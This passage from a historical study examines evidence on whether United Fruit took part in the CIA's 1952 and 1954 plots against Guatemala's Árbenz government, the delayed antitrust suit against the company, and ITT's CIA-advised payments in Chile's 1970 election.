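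The rebels were also gathering help from neighbouring dictators. Somoza promised landing craft, bombers and a base. Rafael Trujillo, who ruled the Dominican Republic, offered arms, aircraft, men and money. In return he asked the rebels to kill four Dominicans living in Guatemala. Castillo Armas, whose own squads were already preparing similar killings, agreed but insisted on waiting until the day of the invasion to preserve secrecy.

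### The State Department "stops the show"

Smith approved the aid on 9 September, and on 4 October he told his staff to "get the show on the road". Four days later the State Department called off the plan. The CIA blamed the Somozas. During a visit to Panama, the dictator's son had asked Miller where the "machinery" was, meaning the weapons. The Nicaraguan and Dominican ambassadors had also come to Mann to discuss the plan. According to the histories the editors cite, Secretary of State Dean Acheson learned that a ship was carrying arms from New Orleans to Nicaragua and persuaded Truman to stop it.

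On 8 October, Bruce, Miller, Mann and another State Department official met a CIA delegation led by Frank Wisner, the head of the agency's covert operations. Wisner said the CIA had believed it had the department's approval and would stop if it did not. Bruce replied that since the agency needed an export permit, he had to disapprove of "the entire deal". He did not object to the CIA giving the rebels money, because he thought it could do so securely, but he and his colleagues worried that someone might trace the weapons to Washington.

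At this meeting Miller recalled telling Dulles and Hedden in July that a large American company must be protected "almost as strongly as the United States ...". His reasons were that South Americans made no political distinction between the two, and that the department had to get the company out of trouble when it got into it.

Miller seems to have meant that the government would have to protect the company from exposure, not that it should fight for United Fruit's property, though the remark sounds that way on its own. He had just said that supplying arms was too risky, though he had no objection to money. A company caught helping a revolt would be nearly as damaging as a government caught doing so. Both of his reasons concern what would happen if the company got into trouble, not the value of its land. On this reading, the remark is also evidence that a large American company was part of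 the plan that the CIA put to the State Department on 10 July. Miller named no company, at least in the CIA's minutes, but it is hard to think of another that fits as well as United Fruit.

At the end of the meeting, the State Department officials expressed surprise that a certain party "should be again mixing up in a Central American revolution", and warned the CIA against using it as a go-between. The reviewers removed the name, but the minutes refer to the party as "it", which suggests an organization rather than a man like Corcoran. The word "again" would fit United Fruit, given Zemurray's part in the earlier Honduran revolt, although he was running a different firm at the time of that revolt. Another business or a group of exiles might also have had such a history, so the remark adds to the suspicion against the company but doesn't settle the question.

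That night J. C. King, who ran the CIA's Western Hemisphere Division, told several others the news in one of their offices, and they discussed what to do with the weapons. A ship was due in New Orleans the following Monday, and one man was sure he could re-route "his ship" to a place the CIA controlled. The minutes identified him only by his initials, which the reviewers removed.

Accounts usually describe the ship as a United Fruit freighter. The minutes neither confirm this nor rule it out, but they show that someone at the meeting could direct a merchant ship, and United Fruit's fleet called at New Orleans regularly. Together with the meetings in March, the plan to leave transport to interested parties and Miller's remark, this makes a good circumstantial case that the company was lending the CIA its facilities. Each piece of evidence could be explained another way, but explaining them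 all that way would require several coincidences.

On the morning of 9 October, General Smith explained the cancellation to another man whose initials the reviewers withheld. The man protested that "we" had responsibilities to the people already in the field. He thought the State Department might soon change its mind, and Smith agreed. Smith then telephoned Bruce, who was surprised to hear that the shipment had all its clearances but did not object to the CIA sending it to a secure CIA location. Smith also approved $15,000 to feed Castillo Armas's men.

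The CIA worded its message to Castillo Armas as if it came from private sympathizers, writing that "the United States Government" had discovered and stopped the shipment and that "our group" was considering its next step. United Fruit's well-known grievances made such a story believable, whether or not the company was putting up the money.

### PBSUCCESS: a government operation

Two days after the halt, the CIA circulated a report from an unnamed source who had recently left Guatemala and knew members of the government. The source thought that Árbenz took his ideas from Roosevelt's New Deal and wanted to stop Guatemala from being a "subsidiary of United Fruit". He also thought that Árbenz believed he was using the Communists but underestimated how far they had got into his government. The CIA later received many darker assessments, which prevailed under Eisenhower.

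PBSUCCESS differed from the 1952 plan, PBFORTUNE, mainly in its backing. From August 1953 the CIA could call on the departments of State and Defense for support. The budget, usually put at about $3 million, was roughly thirteen times what PBFORTUNE's planners had requested. The agency set up a separate headquarters in Florida, code-named LINCOLN. It no longer had to seek private funding or find a syndicate to buy arms.

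The CIA may still have wanted practical help from businessmen. If any United Fruit employee took part in PBSUCCESS, the name is most likely on the redacted list of people the CIA vetted for economic warfare in October 1953. There is no comparable trace of the company in the military side of the operation.

The Guatemalan government was sure that United Fruit was arming its enemies. In January 1954 it published documents exposing the plot. According to a newspaper report quoted by the Office of the Historian, Guatemala accused the "Government of the North" of endorsing the plan and the company of supplying the arms. The State Department refused to "dignify" the charges. That May, Guillermo Toriello, by then foreign minister, told Ambassador Peurifoy that the company was paying for Castillo Armas's troops. Toriello gave no sign of knowing about the American government's part, according to the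 commentary on Peurifoy's telegram in the College of Wooster's *Document 5*.

Toriello was right that the rebels had American money, but the money that can be traced came from the CIA. United Fruit could have added some of its own. If Toriello was wrong to attribute the money to the company, the mistake was natural for a Guatemalan official and convenient for the CIA.

### How 480 men beat an army

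Castillo Armas's force of about 480 could not defeat the Guatemalan army in battle, and the planners knew it. A CIA draft of 1 June 1954, in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, Guatemala, 1952-1954*, gives the operation's "basic concept" as requiring the army itself to move against Árbenz. The invasion, the radio broadcasts and the air raids were all meant to get its officers to do so.

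The invasion could also hinder the CIA's efforts to win over the army. A CIA officer with the cover name Graham Page, who was trying to recruit army commanders, reported on 1 June that some of them detested Castillo Armas, thought of his movement as a "foreign invasion", and would defend the government more stubbornly if they knew he was involved. Page believed that only a clear threat of American intervention could change their minds, and wrote that the push had to come from "United States heat". Under such a threat, they could save the country from the marines by removing Árbenz themselves.

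A week later Page had almost given up. The police had raided the home of one of Castillo Armas's main supporters and found incriminating papers, and on 8 June the government suspended constitutional guarantees. Page saw no chance of winning over the high command while Árbenz looked strong. The Florida headquarters told him to stay and spread word that worse was coming. It was preparing more leaflet drops and broadcasts, and five-man teams to attack Communists and their property but not the army.

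The planners also considered murder. In early June CIA officers were working on a "disposal list" of Guatemalans. One officer complained that its information was out of date and that some of the people on it might not be Communists. He recommended more research before anyone acted on the list.

The exiles crossed the border on 18 June and soon ran into trouble. The radio campaign, code-named SHERWOOD, was meant to make a small force sound unstoppable, and aircraft made the threat more credible. When Árbenz fell, the Florida headquarters told the broadcasters to announce that the "army of liberation" would march on the capital, and that bombing would begin at noon the next day unless the new leaders accepted its terms. Headquarters also wanted the pilots to put on a "maximum air show". On 27 June, rebel aircraft sank a British freighter by mistake. The next day Allen Dulles, by then CIA director,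 told his brother that the enemy still had the stronger forces and that "our side" needed more air power.

As the pressure weakened the officers' support for him, Árbenz ordered the army to arm peasants and labour organizations. The Foreign Service Journal describes this order as the mistake that cost him what loyalty he had left. On 27 June the army chief, Colonel Carlos Enrique Díaz, let Peurifoy know that the officers wanted to hand the government to a junta. After a day of talks they agreed that Díaz would become president that night. Árbenz resigned in a broadcast that blamed the United States and accused American airmen of killing civilians.

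This wasn't enough for Peurifoy or the CIA, who wanted Castillo Armas in power. On 28 June Díaz formed a junta with two other colonels that would not say whether it would meet Castillo Armas. "We have been double-crossed," the CIA station reported, and it urged the Florida headquarters to bomb the capital before the next meeting: "Bombs would persuade them fast." By the next morning Colonel Elfego Monzón, whom the CIA thought friendly, had taken over the junta and was ready to arrange a cease-fire, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From Operation PBSUCCESS Headquarters in Florida to the Mission Broadcasting Station*.

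CIA officers and the ambassador bargained with the colonels, and the CIA's Florida headquarters ordered the air strikes. United Fruit had a strong interest in the result, but no one from the company appears in any of these exchanges.

### An embarrassing friend

The CIA's correspondence that June mentioned the company mostly as a problem. In mid-May the State Department had announced that Guatemala was receiving a weapons shipment from eastern Europe. Toriello answered that Washington was making a fuss about the weapons to pressure his government over the company's land claim. Tracy Barnes, one of the operation's senior officers, thought this a shrewd argument. Writing under a cover name on 2 June, he called the State Department's formal claim of 20 April "unfortunately timed". He suggested that either the department or the company offer to take the claim to the World Court, so that it would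 no longer be between the two governments.

In a second dispatch Barnes recommended that United Fruit and other American firms run a public relations campaign about how well they treated their workers. He called it "long overdue" and wrote that headquarters might suggest it to the company directly "if possible and advisable". This cautious wording suggests that the company was not closely involved in PBSUCCESS, since Barnes would probably then have known whether anyone could talk to it. But headquarters may have had a contact that it kept secret from him.

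Some of the American government's plans would have hurt United Fruit. On 7 June Henry Holland, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, wanted American groups to campaign against buying Guatemalan coffee and bananas. Most of those bananas were United Fruit's. He hoped to use the resulting public anger to persuade other Latin American governments to support a meeting against Guatemala. He also thought that in a blockade, stopping American ships would damage Guatemala's trade more than stopping European ones. United Fruit's fleet carried much of that trade. Both ideas show that Holland was willing to let the company lose some money. They don't prove that he was indifferent to it, since it stood to gain far more from Árbenz's fall than it would lose from a few weeks without banana sales.

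Meanwhile, according to CIA minutes of 9 June, nine days before the invasion, Corcoran had been attacking the agency, trying to "penetrate" the PBSUCCESS operation, and making barely disguised threats to cause the CIA trouble in Congress. The officials present ordered that nobody talk to him without the director's permission. Two of them said they knew of no one in the Florida headquarters who had been in touch with him.

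The minutes don't record what Corcoran wanted, which may have been information or a say in the plans. He would hardly have needed threats to get it if United Fruit had been helping to run the operation. In the spring of 1952 he could reach the CIA director with a proposal for a revolt, but by June 1954 the agency's staff had orders not to speak to him. Allen Dulles could make exceptions, so he and Corcoran could still have spoken privately.

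After the fighting started, the CIA worried that Castillo Armas looked like United Fruit's man. On 27 June, headquarters noted that people were drawing this conclusion because he never attacked the company. In the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Central Intelligence Agency to Operation PBSUCCESS Headquarters in Florida*, headquarters asked the rebel radio for "one more adverse reference" to United Fruit, so the radio had evidently criticized the company before. Headquarters suggested saying that the new government would not tolerate the company's outdated methods and poor labour relations.

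Later that day Wisner drafted a message for the French news agency, Agence France-Presse, which could use it if it didn't reveal the source. "The United Fruit Co. simply does not figure in this thing at all," he wrote. He added that Castillo Armas would probably soon make public his "private determination" to stop the company's reactionary practices.

This is the flattest denial in the CIA's papers, but it deserves very little weight because Wisner wrote it for newspaper readers. In the same message he described the invasion as a Guatemalan uprising by "a handful of brave but maybe pathetically comical exiles" and did not mention that the CIA had armed and paid them. As for the rebel leader's private determination, less than eight hours later the Florida headquarters passed on an urgent recommendation from Allen Dulles that Castillo Armas "emphatically declare independence" from United Fruit.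 The CIA was to prepare the statement for him, which would promise free unions, a smaller role for foreign capital and protection against "predatory financial powers".

On 28 June the Florida headquarters also suggested, for the same purpose, that George Meany, the president of the American Federation of Labor, repeat an earlier offer of American labour's help with democratic social reforms in Guatemala. This would make it harder to claim that only United Fruit's management was behind the rebels. The CIA's promises to workers meant little, given what Castillo Armas went on to do. They are good evidence that the agency thought a public connection with the company would endanger the new government, but they do not rule out a private one.

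The Foreign Service Journal concluded in 2004 that there was "no proof" that United Fruit had any role in organizing or executing the coup. This is a fair summary for 1954, but so many names are missing from the CIA's files that the lack of proof doesn't establish that the company had no role. The conclusion also applies only to the coup that succeeded, so it doesn't rule out that the company helped with the failed plot two years earlier. Nor does it address the separate argument that United Fruit persuaded Eisenhower's officials to want Árbenz gone.

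### United Fruit's place on the list

| Form of involvement | PBFORTUNE, 1952 | PBSUCCESS, 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading officials | Corcoran asked the CIA director to help the rebels | Lobbying in Congress and the press; Corcoran also put pressure on the CIA |
| Offering money | Uncertain; the CIA asked T's clients to pay | No evidence |
| Paying local politicians | Cullather says that the company backed the rebels | The Guatemalan government alleged it, without known corroboration |
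| Lending cover, transport or information | Probable | Possible in economic warfare, where names are missing |
| Planning with an agency | Possible | No evidence, and the CIA ordered its staff to avoid Corcoran |
| Taking part in the overthrow | No overthrow took place | The Guatemalan government alleged it; no proof |

In 1952 United Fruit probably lent cover, transport or information, the fourth form of participation. Whether the fifth form also applies depends on who the unnamed men were. If the man with the ship worked for United Fruit and was also the one who argued with Smith the next morning, the company was close to the planning as well as the transport. Cullather's finding about money is harder to classify, since funding armed rebels would count as taking part in an overthrow if the rebels had carried one out.

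For 1954, only the first form of participation, persuading officials, is proven. By then the CIA had its own money, aircraft and radio station, and an ambassador who could negotiate with the army. It needed little that United Fruit could provide, and it had good reason to hide any connection with the company.

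## The antitrust case against United Fruit and the company's fortunes after the coup

While CIA officers worked to overthrow Árbenz, Justice Department lawyers were preparing to sue United Fruit as an illegal monopoly. The National Security Council delayed the suit for a year, and its members' reasons are some of the best evidence of how much the company's interests mattered to Eisenhower's government.

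### The year's delay

The lawyers relied mainly on the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids monopolies and agreements that restrain trade. The Council's Planning Board summarized their charges in a report of 1 June 1953, which the College of Wooster has excerpted. The lawyers accused the company of fixing prices, dividing up the American market and dumping cheap bananas to hurt its competitors. They also said it reserved space on ships and left it empty so that rivals couldn't use it.

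These charges were about the banana trade in the United States, not land or wages in Guatemala, but the last one resembled the Guatemalan ambassador's complaint about the railway. If the attorney general had sued that summer, he would have made much the same complaint in an American court.

The Planning Board advised against a suit at that time, "regardless of the merits of the action under U.S. law". It argued that branding the company a lawbreaker would "appear to justify Arbenz' position completely" and strengthen his government, which the board considered Communist-dominated. The Council agreed, and the Justice Department held off for a year on national security grounds. The College of Wooster's commentary treats the board's paper as an admission that United Fruit was breaking the law. In the excerpt, though, the board only reports what the Justice Department alleged, without judging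 whether it was true.

United Fruit benefited from the delay because it was quarrelling with a government that Washington also opposed. The board did not argue that the company deserved protection for anything it had done for the CIA. The delay also can't have started as a way to protect PBSUCCESS, because the board wrote ten weeks before the Psychological Strategy Board approved that operation.

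Other companies benefited from similar reasoning. In January 1953 Truman told the Justice Department to drop a criminal investigation of the big oil companies, on national security grounds, and to bring a civil suit instead. The Office of the Historian lists papers on how antitrust law should apply to those companies, including minutes of National Security Council meetings in April 1953 and August 1954. In 1955 the Council was still discussing how antitrust laws affected business abroad. The delay for United Fruit was therefore not a special favour, though the company's connections to senior officials may have helped.

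### The meeting of 17 June 1954

The year ran out just as the invasion was about to start. On 17 June, the day before Castillo Armas's men crossed the border, Robert Cutler reminded the Council that the attorney general was due to raise the case again. He then asked to be excused because the Old Colony Trust Company, the Boston bank he had run before joining Eisenhower's staff, had connections with United Fruit. Those connections were old. TIME reported that soon after Zemurray took control of United Fruit, its directors chose an Old Colony banker, Francis Russell Hart, as president.

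Stanley Barnes, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division (not the CIA's Tracy Barnes), read out a letter about his talks with the company. He had proposed a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. United Fruit insisted that it had broken no law and refused to consider a decree unless the government revealed its evidence. Attorney General Herbert Brownell wanted to sue if the National Security Council did not object on security grounds.

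The minutes, excerpted by the College of Wooster, record where the others stood:

- John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, saw no reason why the Justice Department should not sue at once.
- Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, asked what the company had actually done, and after hearing some examples still doubted that this was the time to sue.
- Eisenhower thought the suit should go ahead if the company had violated the law, as seemed to be the case.
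- Allen Dulles, the CIA director, wanted to wait. He feared that a suit announced in the next few days might support Árbenz's position, but thought this would probably not be so in a month, when the situation in Guatemala "would have been clarified".

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that a suit might help American policy by showing Central Americans that protecting the fruit company was not Washington's only aim, as many of them believed. His one worry, according to the State Department's summary of the meeting, was that the suit might interfere with "certain activities" of the CIA. The College of Wooster's introduction to the minutes mistakenly attributes his brother Allen's warning to him, which makes him look like the company's protector.

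In 1953 the Planning Board had assumed that a suit would seem to confirm what Árbenz said about United Fruit. Foster Dulles now thought a suit would discredit what Árbenz said about the United States. Both arguments about appearances could have been made in either year, but by June 1954 Árbenz might soon be gone, so the government had less to lose by agreeing with him about the company. Allen Dulles still accepted the 1953 argument but thought it would no longer apply within a month.

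Foster Dulles's position counts against the theory that he moved against Árbenz to protect his own shares in United Fruit. A large shareholder would be unlikely to urge the government to sue his own company as a monopolist, especially in a private meeting where he could have stayed quiet or sided with Wilson. This doesn't prove that he owned no shares, and he may have expected the company to survive a lawsuit well enough. But his position is better evidence of his priorities than the undocumented claims about his investments.

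### "Expendable"

The Justice Department filed its suit in the federal court in New Orleans on 2 July 1954. Allen Dulles had wanted a month's delay and got only half of that, but it was long enough, because Árbenz had resigned five days earlier.

Corcoran, the company's lobbyist, tried to find out who was behind the suit. Henry Holland at the State Department denied any involvement. Foster Dulles said he wasn't responsible either, which was true only in the sense that another department had brought the case. On 22 July Corcoran took the matter to J. C. King of the CIA, whose staff had been ordered in June to avoid Corcoran. Joe Montgomery, a United Fruit representative who had just returned from Central America, came with him.

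King's memorandum of the conversation is in the State Department's volume on Guatemala. Corcoran complained that he had never seen anything "more ill timed" than the suit. He said the announcement had weakened the company's bargaining position as it tried to settle a strike in Honduras, and would probably cause trouble in Guatemala too. He compared breaking up United Fruit with breaking up the Austro-Hungarian Empire after the First World War, when there was nothing good to replace it.

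Montgomery asked whether the government considered the company expendable. Before the invasion, he and Corcoran had heard on Capitol Hill that the CIA would bring Árbenz down and then see that United Fruit got the blame. King said he didn't think so. He said he had first learned of the suit from the front page of the *Washington Post* and was sure the CIA had nothing to do with it. He may have believed this, but his own director had discussed the suit's timing with the president five weeks before.

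The rumour about the blame was probably wrong, but understandable. According to CIA notes for a White House briefing that July, the agency's officers had used a cover story with Castillo Armas, claiming to represent a nonexistent group of anti-Communist American businessmen. The notes specify "not United Fruit", but anyone who heard that rich American businessmen were paying for a revolt in Guatemala would have thought of United Fruit first.

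The memorandum also bears on what the company knew before the coup. King asked whether Montgomery still meant to take the steps he had promised if a democratic government came to power in Guatemala. So a senior CIA officer knew that Montgomery had made promises about what the company would do once Árbenz was gone. These could have been general assurances to a diplomat, and the company was probably not helping to plan the operation, since it was getting its news of it from gossip in Congress. Still, the promises suggest more contact between the company and American officials than the rest of the CIA's papers from 1954 do.

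King finally told his visitors to take their political worries to the State Department. Corcoran's friends could get him meetings with some of the most powerful people in Washington, but none of those people would stop the suit or even admit to having supported it.

### What the company had to give up

Barnes preferred to settle such cases, but 20 months after the filing he still had no agreement with United Fruit, according to Time's *The Hemisphere*. He was mainly interested in the banana jobbers, wholesalers who bought the fruit from importers, processed it and resold it. They depended on the company for supplies. The two sides settled on 4 February 1958, just before the trial. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Modified Final Judgment*, a later revision of the decree, notes that the company admitted nothing and that no court ever ruled on the charges.

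Under the terms reported in Time's *Corporations Banana Split*, United Fruit had to create a competitor large enough to import about nine million stems of bananas a year, or 35 percent of United Fruit's own imports in 1957. It could set up a new company and give the shares to its stockholders, sell part of such a company to an outside investor, or sell the assets outright. It also had to give up its holdings in the International Railways of Central America and accept limits on acting as a jobber in the United States.

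This was a severe penalty on paper. United Fruit had 60 percent of the American market, and its main rival, Standard Fruit, had 18 percent. If the new competitor took over 35 percent of United Fruit's sales, it would start with about 21 percent of the market and be larger than Standard. But the company had until the middle of 1966 to submit a plan, and another four years to carry it out. Its president, Kenneth Redmond, said that nothing in the decree materially affected its foreign operations, and investors bid up the shares.

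United Fruit's successor sold its plantations at Bananera, in Guatemala, to the Del Monte Corporation on 14 December 1972, two and a half years after the original deadline and more than eighteen years after the Justice Department had sued. Árbenz had tried to take two-thirds of that estate in August 1953. The American lawsuit forced the successor to give up the estate, but it was paid by a buyer instead of receiving bonds it couldn't sell.

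The court revised the decree in 1978 and set it to lapse ten years after the sale. The revised decree still barred the company from using deals with railways or shipping lines to put its competitors at a disadvantage. This protected rival banana sellers but did nothing for the Guatemalan coffee growers who had complained about the freight rates.

United Fruit's usefulness to American policy won it a delay of only thirteen months in the antitrust suit. Officials postponed the case for reasons unrelated to the company's guilt or innocence, and they did so in secret, so its competitors couldn't object. That is a real danger whenever a company and a government share an enemy. But the Council's aim was to deny Árbenz an argument, not to save the company money, and it dropped the protection once he had gone. Ordinary litigation and a generous timetable, neither of which required a covert operation,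 then gave United Fruit another eighteen years before it had to part with the plantations.

### What United Fruit got from the new government

Castillo Armas gave United Fruit back the land that Árbenz had taken. In return, the company signed a new contract at the end of 1954 that taxed its Guatemalan profits at 30 percent. This was a good deal for a company that had been about to lose most of its Guatemalan land, though less generous than its terms under Ubico.

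Montgomery had told King in July that the company would also turn over the railway and give Guatemala a larger share of its profits. He was waiting for Castillo Armas to raise the subject, because he didn't want people to conclude that United Fruit was responsible for the revolution. King thought this fear was misplaced, since people would expect a company that had just won a revolution to receive concessions rather than make them. The tax did increase Guatemala's share, but the company still had holdings in the railway when the consent decree of 1958 ordered it to give them up.

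The company also had some influence over appointments. Montgomery told King that he had visited Guatemala City on 13 July and met a man (the reviewers removed his name) who worried that Castillo Armas was taking too long to choose a head of the security police. At the man's request, Montgomery spoke to Ambassador Peurifoy, Peurifoy spoke to Castillo Armas, and a Colonel Mendoza got the job. Montgomery may have exaggerated his importance, and the ambassador's word surely counted for more than his. But if the story is true, a United Fruit representative helped choose the head of the security police within three weeks of Árbenz's resignation.

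In 1970 the financier Eli Black merged United Fruit with his own firm to form United Brands, which was soon deep in debt. A hurricane destroyed many of its Honduran plantations in 1974, and Black killed himself in February 1975. Later that year American regulators revealed that the company had agreed to pay the president of Honduras $2.5 million, half in advance, in exchange for lower export taxes. The Honduran army then removed the president from office.

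United Brands became Chiquita in the 1980s. In 2007 the Justice Department won a case against Chiquita for paying the AUC, a Colombian paramilitary group that the United States had listed as a terrorist organization in 2001. Time recounted the case after Colombian victims won a civil suit against the company in 2024.

### What followed for Guatemala

Officers who had abandoned Árbenz did not necessarily want to serve under Castillo Armas, who nearly lost power within a month of taking it. On 2 August 1954 military cadets revolted in the capital. Castillo Armas expected a larger army uprising and told Peurifoy that he planned to "escape" the city that evening and regroup, but the revolt collapsed the same day. Allen Dulles told the National Security Council that the cadets had feared the men of the "liberation army" would take the military posts they hoped for.

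The civil war grew out of another military revolt, a failed one in November 1960. Some of the defeated officers later led the first guerrillas. In 1999 a truth commission backed by the United Nations estimated that the war had killed or "disappeared" more than 200,000 people. Most of the victims it could identify were Maya, and it attributed 93 percent of the violations it documented to the state and its allied paramilitaries.

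The governments and officers of the next four decades made their own decisions, so the coup is not to blame for all of these deaths. But with the opposition parties banned, Guatemalans who still wanted land reform had far fewer peaceful ways to pursue it after 1954.

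## ITT's money in the Chilean election of 1970

Senate investigators found that at least $350,000 of ITT's money reached Allende's opponents before the Chilean election of September 1970, and that CIA officers had advised the company on how to send it. The evidence on United Fruit is much weaker. Nobody has established how much money it gave to Árbenz's enemies, or whether it gave them any in 1954.

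### What ITT stood to lose

ITT came to Chile in 1927, when Chiltelco received a fifty-year concession to run the telephones. ITT put $40 million of new financing into the business during the 1960s. Sobel (2023), in *ITT Actions Cause Suspicion of Involvement in a Chilean Coup*, reports that an audit late in that decade put Chiltelco's net worth at $200 million, and that both the company and the Chilean government accepted the audit. ITT then sold a minority of the shares and valued its remaining stake at $153 million. That may be a little high, since *ITT in Chile* (1972), an article by critics of the company, gives the stake as 70 percent, which would have been worth $140 million at the audited figure.

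Chiltelco was also a safe investment, as long as the government remained friendly. In 1969 President Eduardo Frei's administration agreed to guarantee it a profit of at least 10 percent a year. ITT's other Chilean businesses made telephone equipment, printed directories, handled international communications and ran hotels. According to *ITT in Chile*, the company's six affiliates in the country employed about 8,000 workers and were worth some $200 million, and only the copper companies Anaconda and Kennecott had more invested there.

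U.S. government insurance against expropriation covered about $92 million of ITT's investment in Chiltelco, which left $61 million uninsured by ITT's valuation. If ITT expected to lose the whole uninsured sum under Allende and nothing under Alessandri, a campaign gift of $350,000 would pay for itself by lowering Allende's chances of winning by only 0.6 of a percentage point.

Peru, Ecuador and Brazil had recently nationalized ITT's telephone companies on terms that *ITT in Chile* calls extremely favourable to the company. But Harold Geneen, ITT's chairman, was thinking of Cuba, where Fidel Castro had seized the company's telephone system without much protest from President Eisenhower. Sobel writes that Geneen feared Nixon would be just as passive.

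### The offer of 1964

Other American businessmen had already tried to pay for a secret campaign against Allende in 1964, when he ran against Frei, a Christian Democrat who promised land reform and partial state ownership of the copper mines. The CIA spent about $3 million on that election and paid more than half the cost of Frei's campaign. A group of American businessmen in Chile offered the government another $1.5 million to spend covertly. The 303 Committee, as the 40 Committee was then called, turned them down. According to the Church Committee, the 303 Committee decided that business money was "neither a secure way nor an honorable way of doing business", and this became the rule for later offers.

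Although the US government refused money from businesses in 1964, the CIA passed off government money as private. In a paper of 1 April 1964, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Selected Documents on the 1964 Election in Chile* (2004), the agency asked for $750,000 to use against Allende and proposed telling the recipients that the money came from unofficial American sources. It wanted Frei to guess that the money came from the government, which would give the CIA some leverage over him, but to have no proof. The agency had used a similar story in Guatemala, where its officers posed as representatives of rich American businessmen.

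The US government, not the companies, chose which candidate to back. In January 1964 J. C. King, who still ran the CIA's Western Hemisphere Division ten years after the coup in Guatemala, wrote that private industry would be better off under Julio Durán, the candidate of a right-wing coalition. He expected a Christian Democratic government to restrict business further. The US government was paying both parties at the time. After Durán's coalition collapsed that spring, it put most of its money behind Frei, the Christian Democrat, because he could beat Allende. King also noted that businessmen thought an Allende victory less likely than the CIA did, so the agency's alarm evidently didn't come from them.

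Companies may still have been involved in the 1964 campaign despite the refusal. *US and ITT in Chile*, a 1973 press article kept in the CIA's files, says that ITT and the American government both paid for an earlier campaign against Allende. This was probably the 1964 campaign, although the article calls that election his first attempt at the presidency. The Church Committee also later noted new information on companies in 1964, which is another reason not to rule out their involvement.

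John McCone, who had been the director of the CIA during the 1964 campaign, was on ITT's board by 1970. CIA documents show that he told Geneen about the U.S. government's part in the earlier election and about the businessmen's offer. Many people in Chile and in American companies already knew that Washington had backed Allende's opponents, but the offer was probably less well known. McCone could also reach Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1970, by telephone.

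### A policy against backing candidates

Allende ran in 1970 against Jorge Alessandri, a conservative former president aged 74, and Radomiro Tomic, the Christian Democrat. Frei could not run again. On 25 March the 40 Committee decided that the CIA would conduct a "spoiling" operation of propaganda and other work against Allende's coalition, without supporting any candidate. The committee gave the operation $135,000 at first and another $300,000 on 27 June.

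State Department officials disliked even this. Edward Korry, the ambassador in Santiago, kept a log of the year's decisions, which he later sent to Kissinger. Korry wrote in *Backchannel Message From the Ambassador to Chile (Korry)* that officials had agreed in January to a modest program on condition that nobody used it to support Alessandri. When he asked for more money in June, the department reminded him that it would expect to suspend the program if it were used that way.

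On 10 April Anaconda's chairman asked the State Department to join the company in giving Alessandri massive support. He got no encouragement. Korry argued strongly against it, writing that Anaconda's judgment and discretion had been consistently disastrous, and that Alessandri was well ahead and could find his own funds. He also thought that a large sum from the United States would be impossible to keep secret.

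By June, Alessandri's lead had shrunk, and Korry wanted to do more. He reported that American businessmen in Chile had started raising money for propaganda against Allende, separately from Anaconda, and that a Chilean group had promised to match it. He asked the government to add to their fund. When the State Department questioned this, Korry conceded that the United States would indirectly support Alessandri "willy-nilly". Some of the groups that could reach women and Protestants were already working for Alessandri, and money they received for propaganda against Allende would free their other money for his campaign. So the ban on supporting a candidate was already failing to prevent indirect support before ITT approached the CIA in Washington.

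### Geneen's request

According to the Church Committee, a CIA officer in Santiago met ITT representatives in July and told them that Alessandri could use financial help. The CIA station suggested a person who could safely carry the money to the campaign. Shortly afterwards McCone telephoned Helms, which led to a meeting between Geneen and William Broe, who by then headed the Western Hemisphere Division.

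They met on 16 July. According to a CIA summary written in 1978, Geneen said that ITT had decided to help Alessandri financially, and asked whether the agency would take money from ITT and other American companies and pass it on to him. If it would not, Geneen wanted advice on the best way for ITT to get the money to Alessandri. Geneen probably knew from McCone that the government had refused such an offer in 1964, which may be why he had a second request ready.

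Geneen also argued that Washington should be involved because it had guaranteed the investment in Chile. If Allende took Chiltelco without paying, the federal insurer might owe ITT $92 million, so the government also had a financial interest in the election. But the insurance also meant that ITT had less to lose than it claimed.

Broe replied that the CIA could not and would not take the money or pass it on. He said the U.S. government was not supporting any candidate, although it was "most anxious" that Allende lose and was taking steps to defeat him. He also said the CIA would look into ways to get funds into Chile.

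In later meetings, ITT offered the CIA $1 million, and the CIA again refused. Geneen offered the same sum again in September for a different purpose, and accounts of the affair sometimes treat the two offers as one.

The CIA and the Senate staff disagree about who began the dialogue between the agency and ITT. In a list of "myths and facts" in the same file, the CIA insists that ITT did, through McCone's telephone call. The Senate staff put the conversation in Santiago first, which would mean that a CIA officer invited the company to contribute before its chairman offered anything. The staff's version is more credible, because the CIA wrote its list to defend itself. Still, Geneen told Broe that ITT had already made its decision, and he may have made it before the officer in Santiago raised the subject. If so, the officer encouraged a company that was already willing to give.

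### What the refusal left open

The CIA refused to hold ITT's money but helped the company spend it. ITT asked the agency about a person who might carry funds to Alessandri's campaign, and the agency confirmed he was reliable. He was probably the person the CIA's station had suggested.

A second channel led to the National Party, the conservative party supporting Alessandri. The CIA was more involved in this channel, advising ITT on a secure way to pass the money through two of the agency's own "assets", people in Chile who secretly worked with it. The same two people were also receiving CIA money for the spoiling operation, which was not supposed to support a candidate, even though ITT's money was meant to support Alessandri.

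ITT's representatives met CIA officers frequently before the election, in Chile and the United States, and kept them informed of how much they were paying and how. Other American companies together gave about as much as ITT. The CIA learned of those payments but did not help with them. The Church Committee gives these amounts for the campaign:

| Source | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| ITT | $250,000 | Alessandri's campaign |
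| ITT | $100,000 | National Party |
| Other American companies | About $350,000 | Support for Alessandri |
| CIA | $800,000 to $1,000,000 | Covert action to affect the result |
| Cuba, by the CIA's estimate | About $350,000 | Allende's campaign |
| Soviet Union | Unknown | Allende's campaign |

The companies' $700,000 was at least 70 percent of what the CIA spent, and well above the $435,000 that the 40 Committee had authorized. Unlike the CIA's money, it could go directly to a candidate. In practice, the companies paid for the part of the campaign against Allende that official policy had ruled out, and the CIA showed ITT how to do this.

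In 1978 CIA director Stansfield Turner told the president that ITT and the agency had been "following parallel programs". That is roughly right for the months before the election, except that both programs used those two assets. By the election, ITT had engaged in the first three forms of involvement: lobbying officials, offering money for a secret operation and paying local politicians. The evidence for the fifth, planning with an agency, is weak at this stage. The meetings were about where ITT's own money should go, and there is no sign that the company helped decide the content or targets of the CIA's propaganda.

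### Whether the CIA had authority

The Senate staff asked, but did not answer, whether the CIA was authorized "to act on its own" in advising ITT when the government was not supporting any candidate, even covertly.

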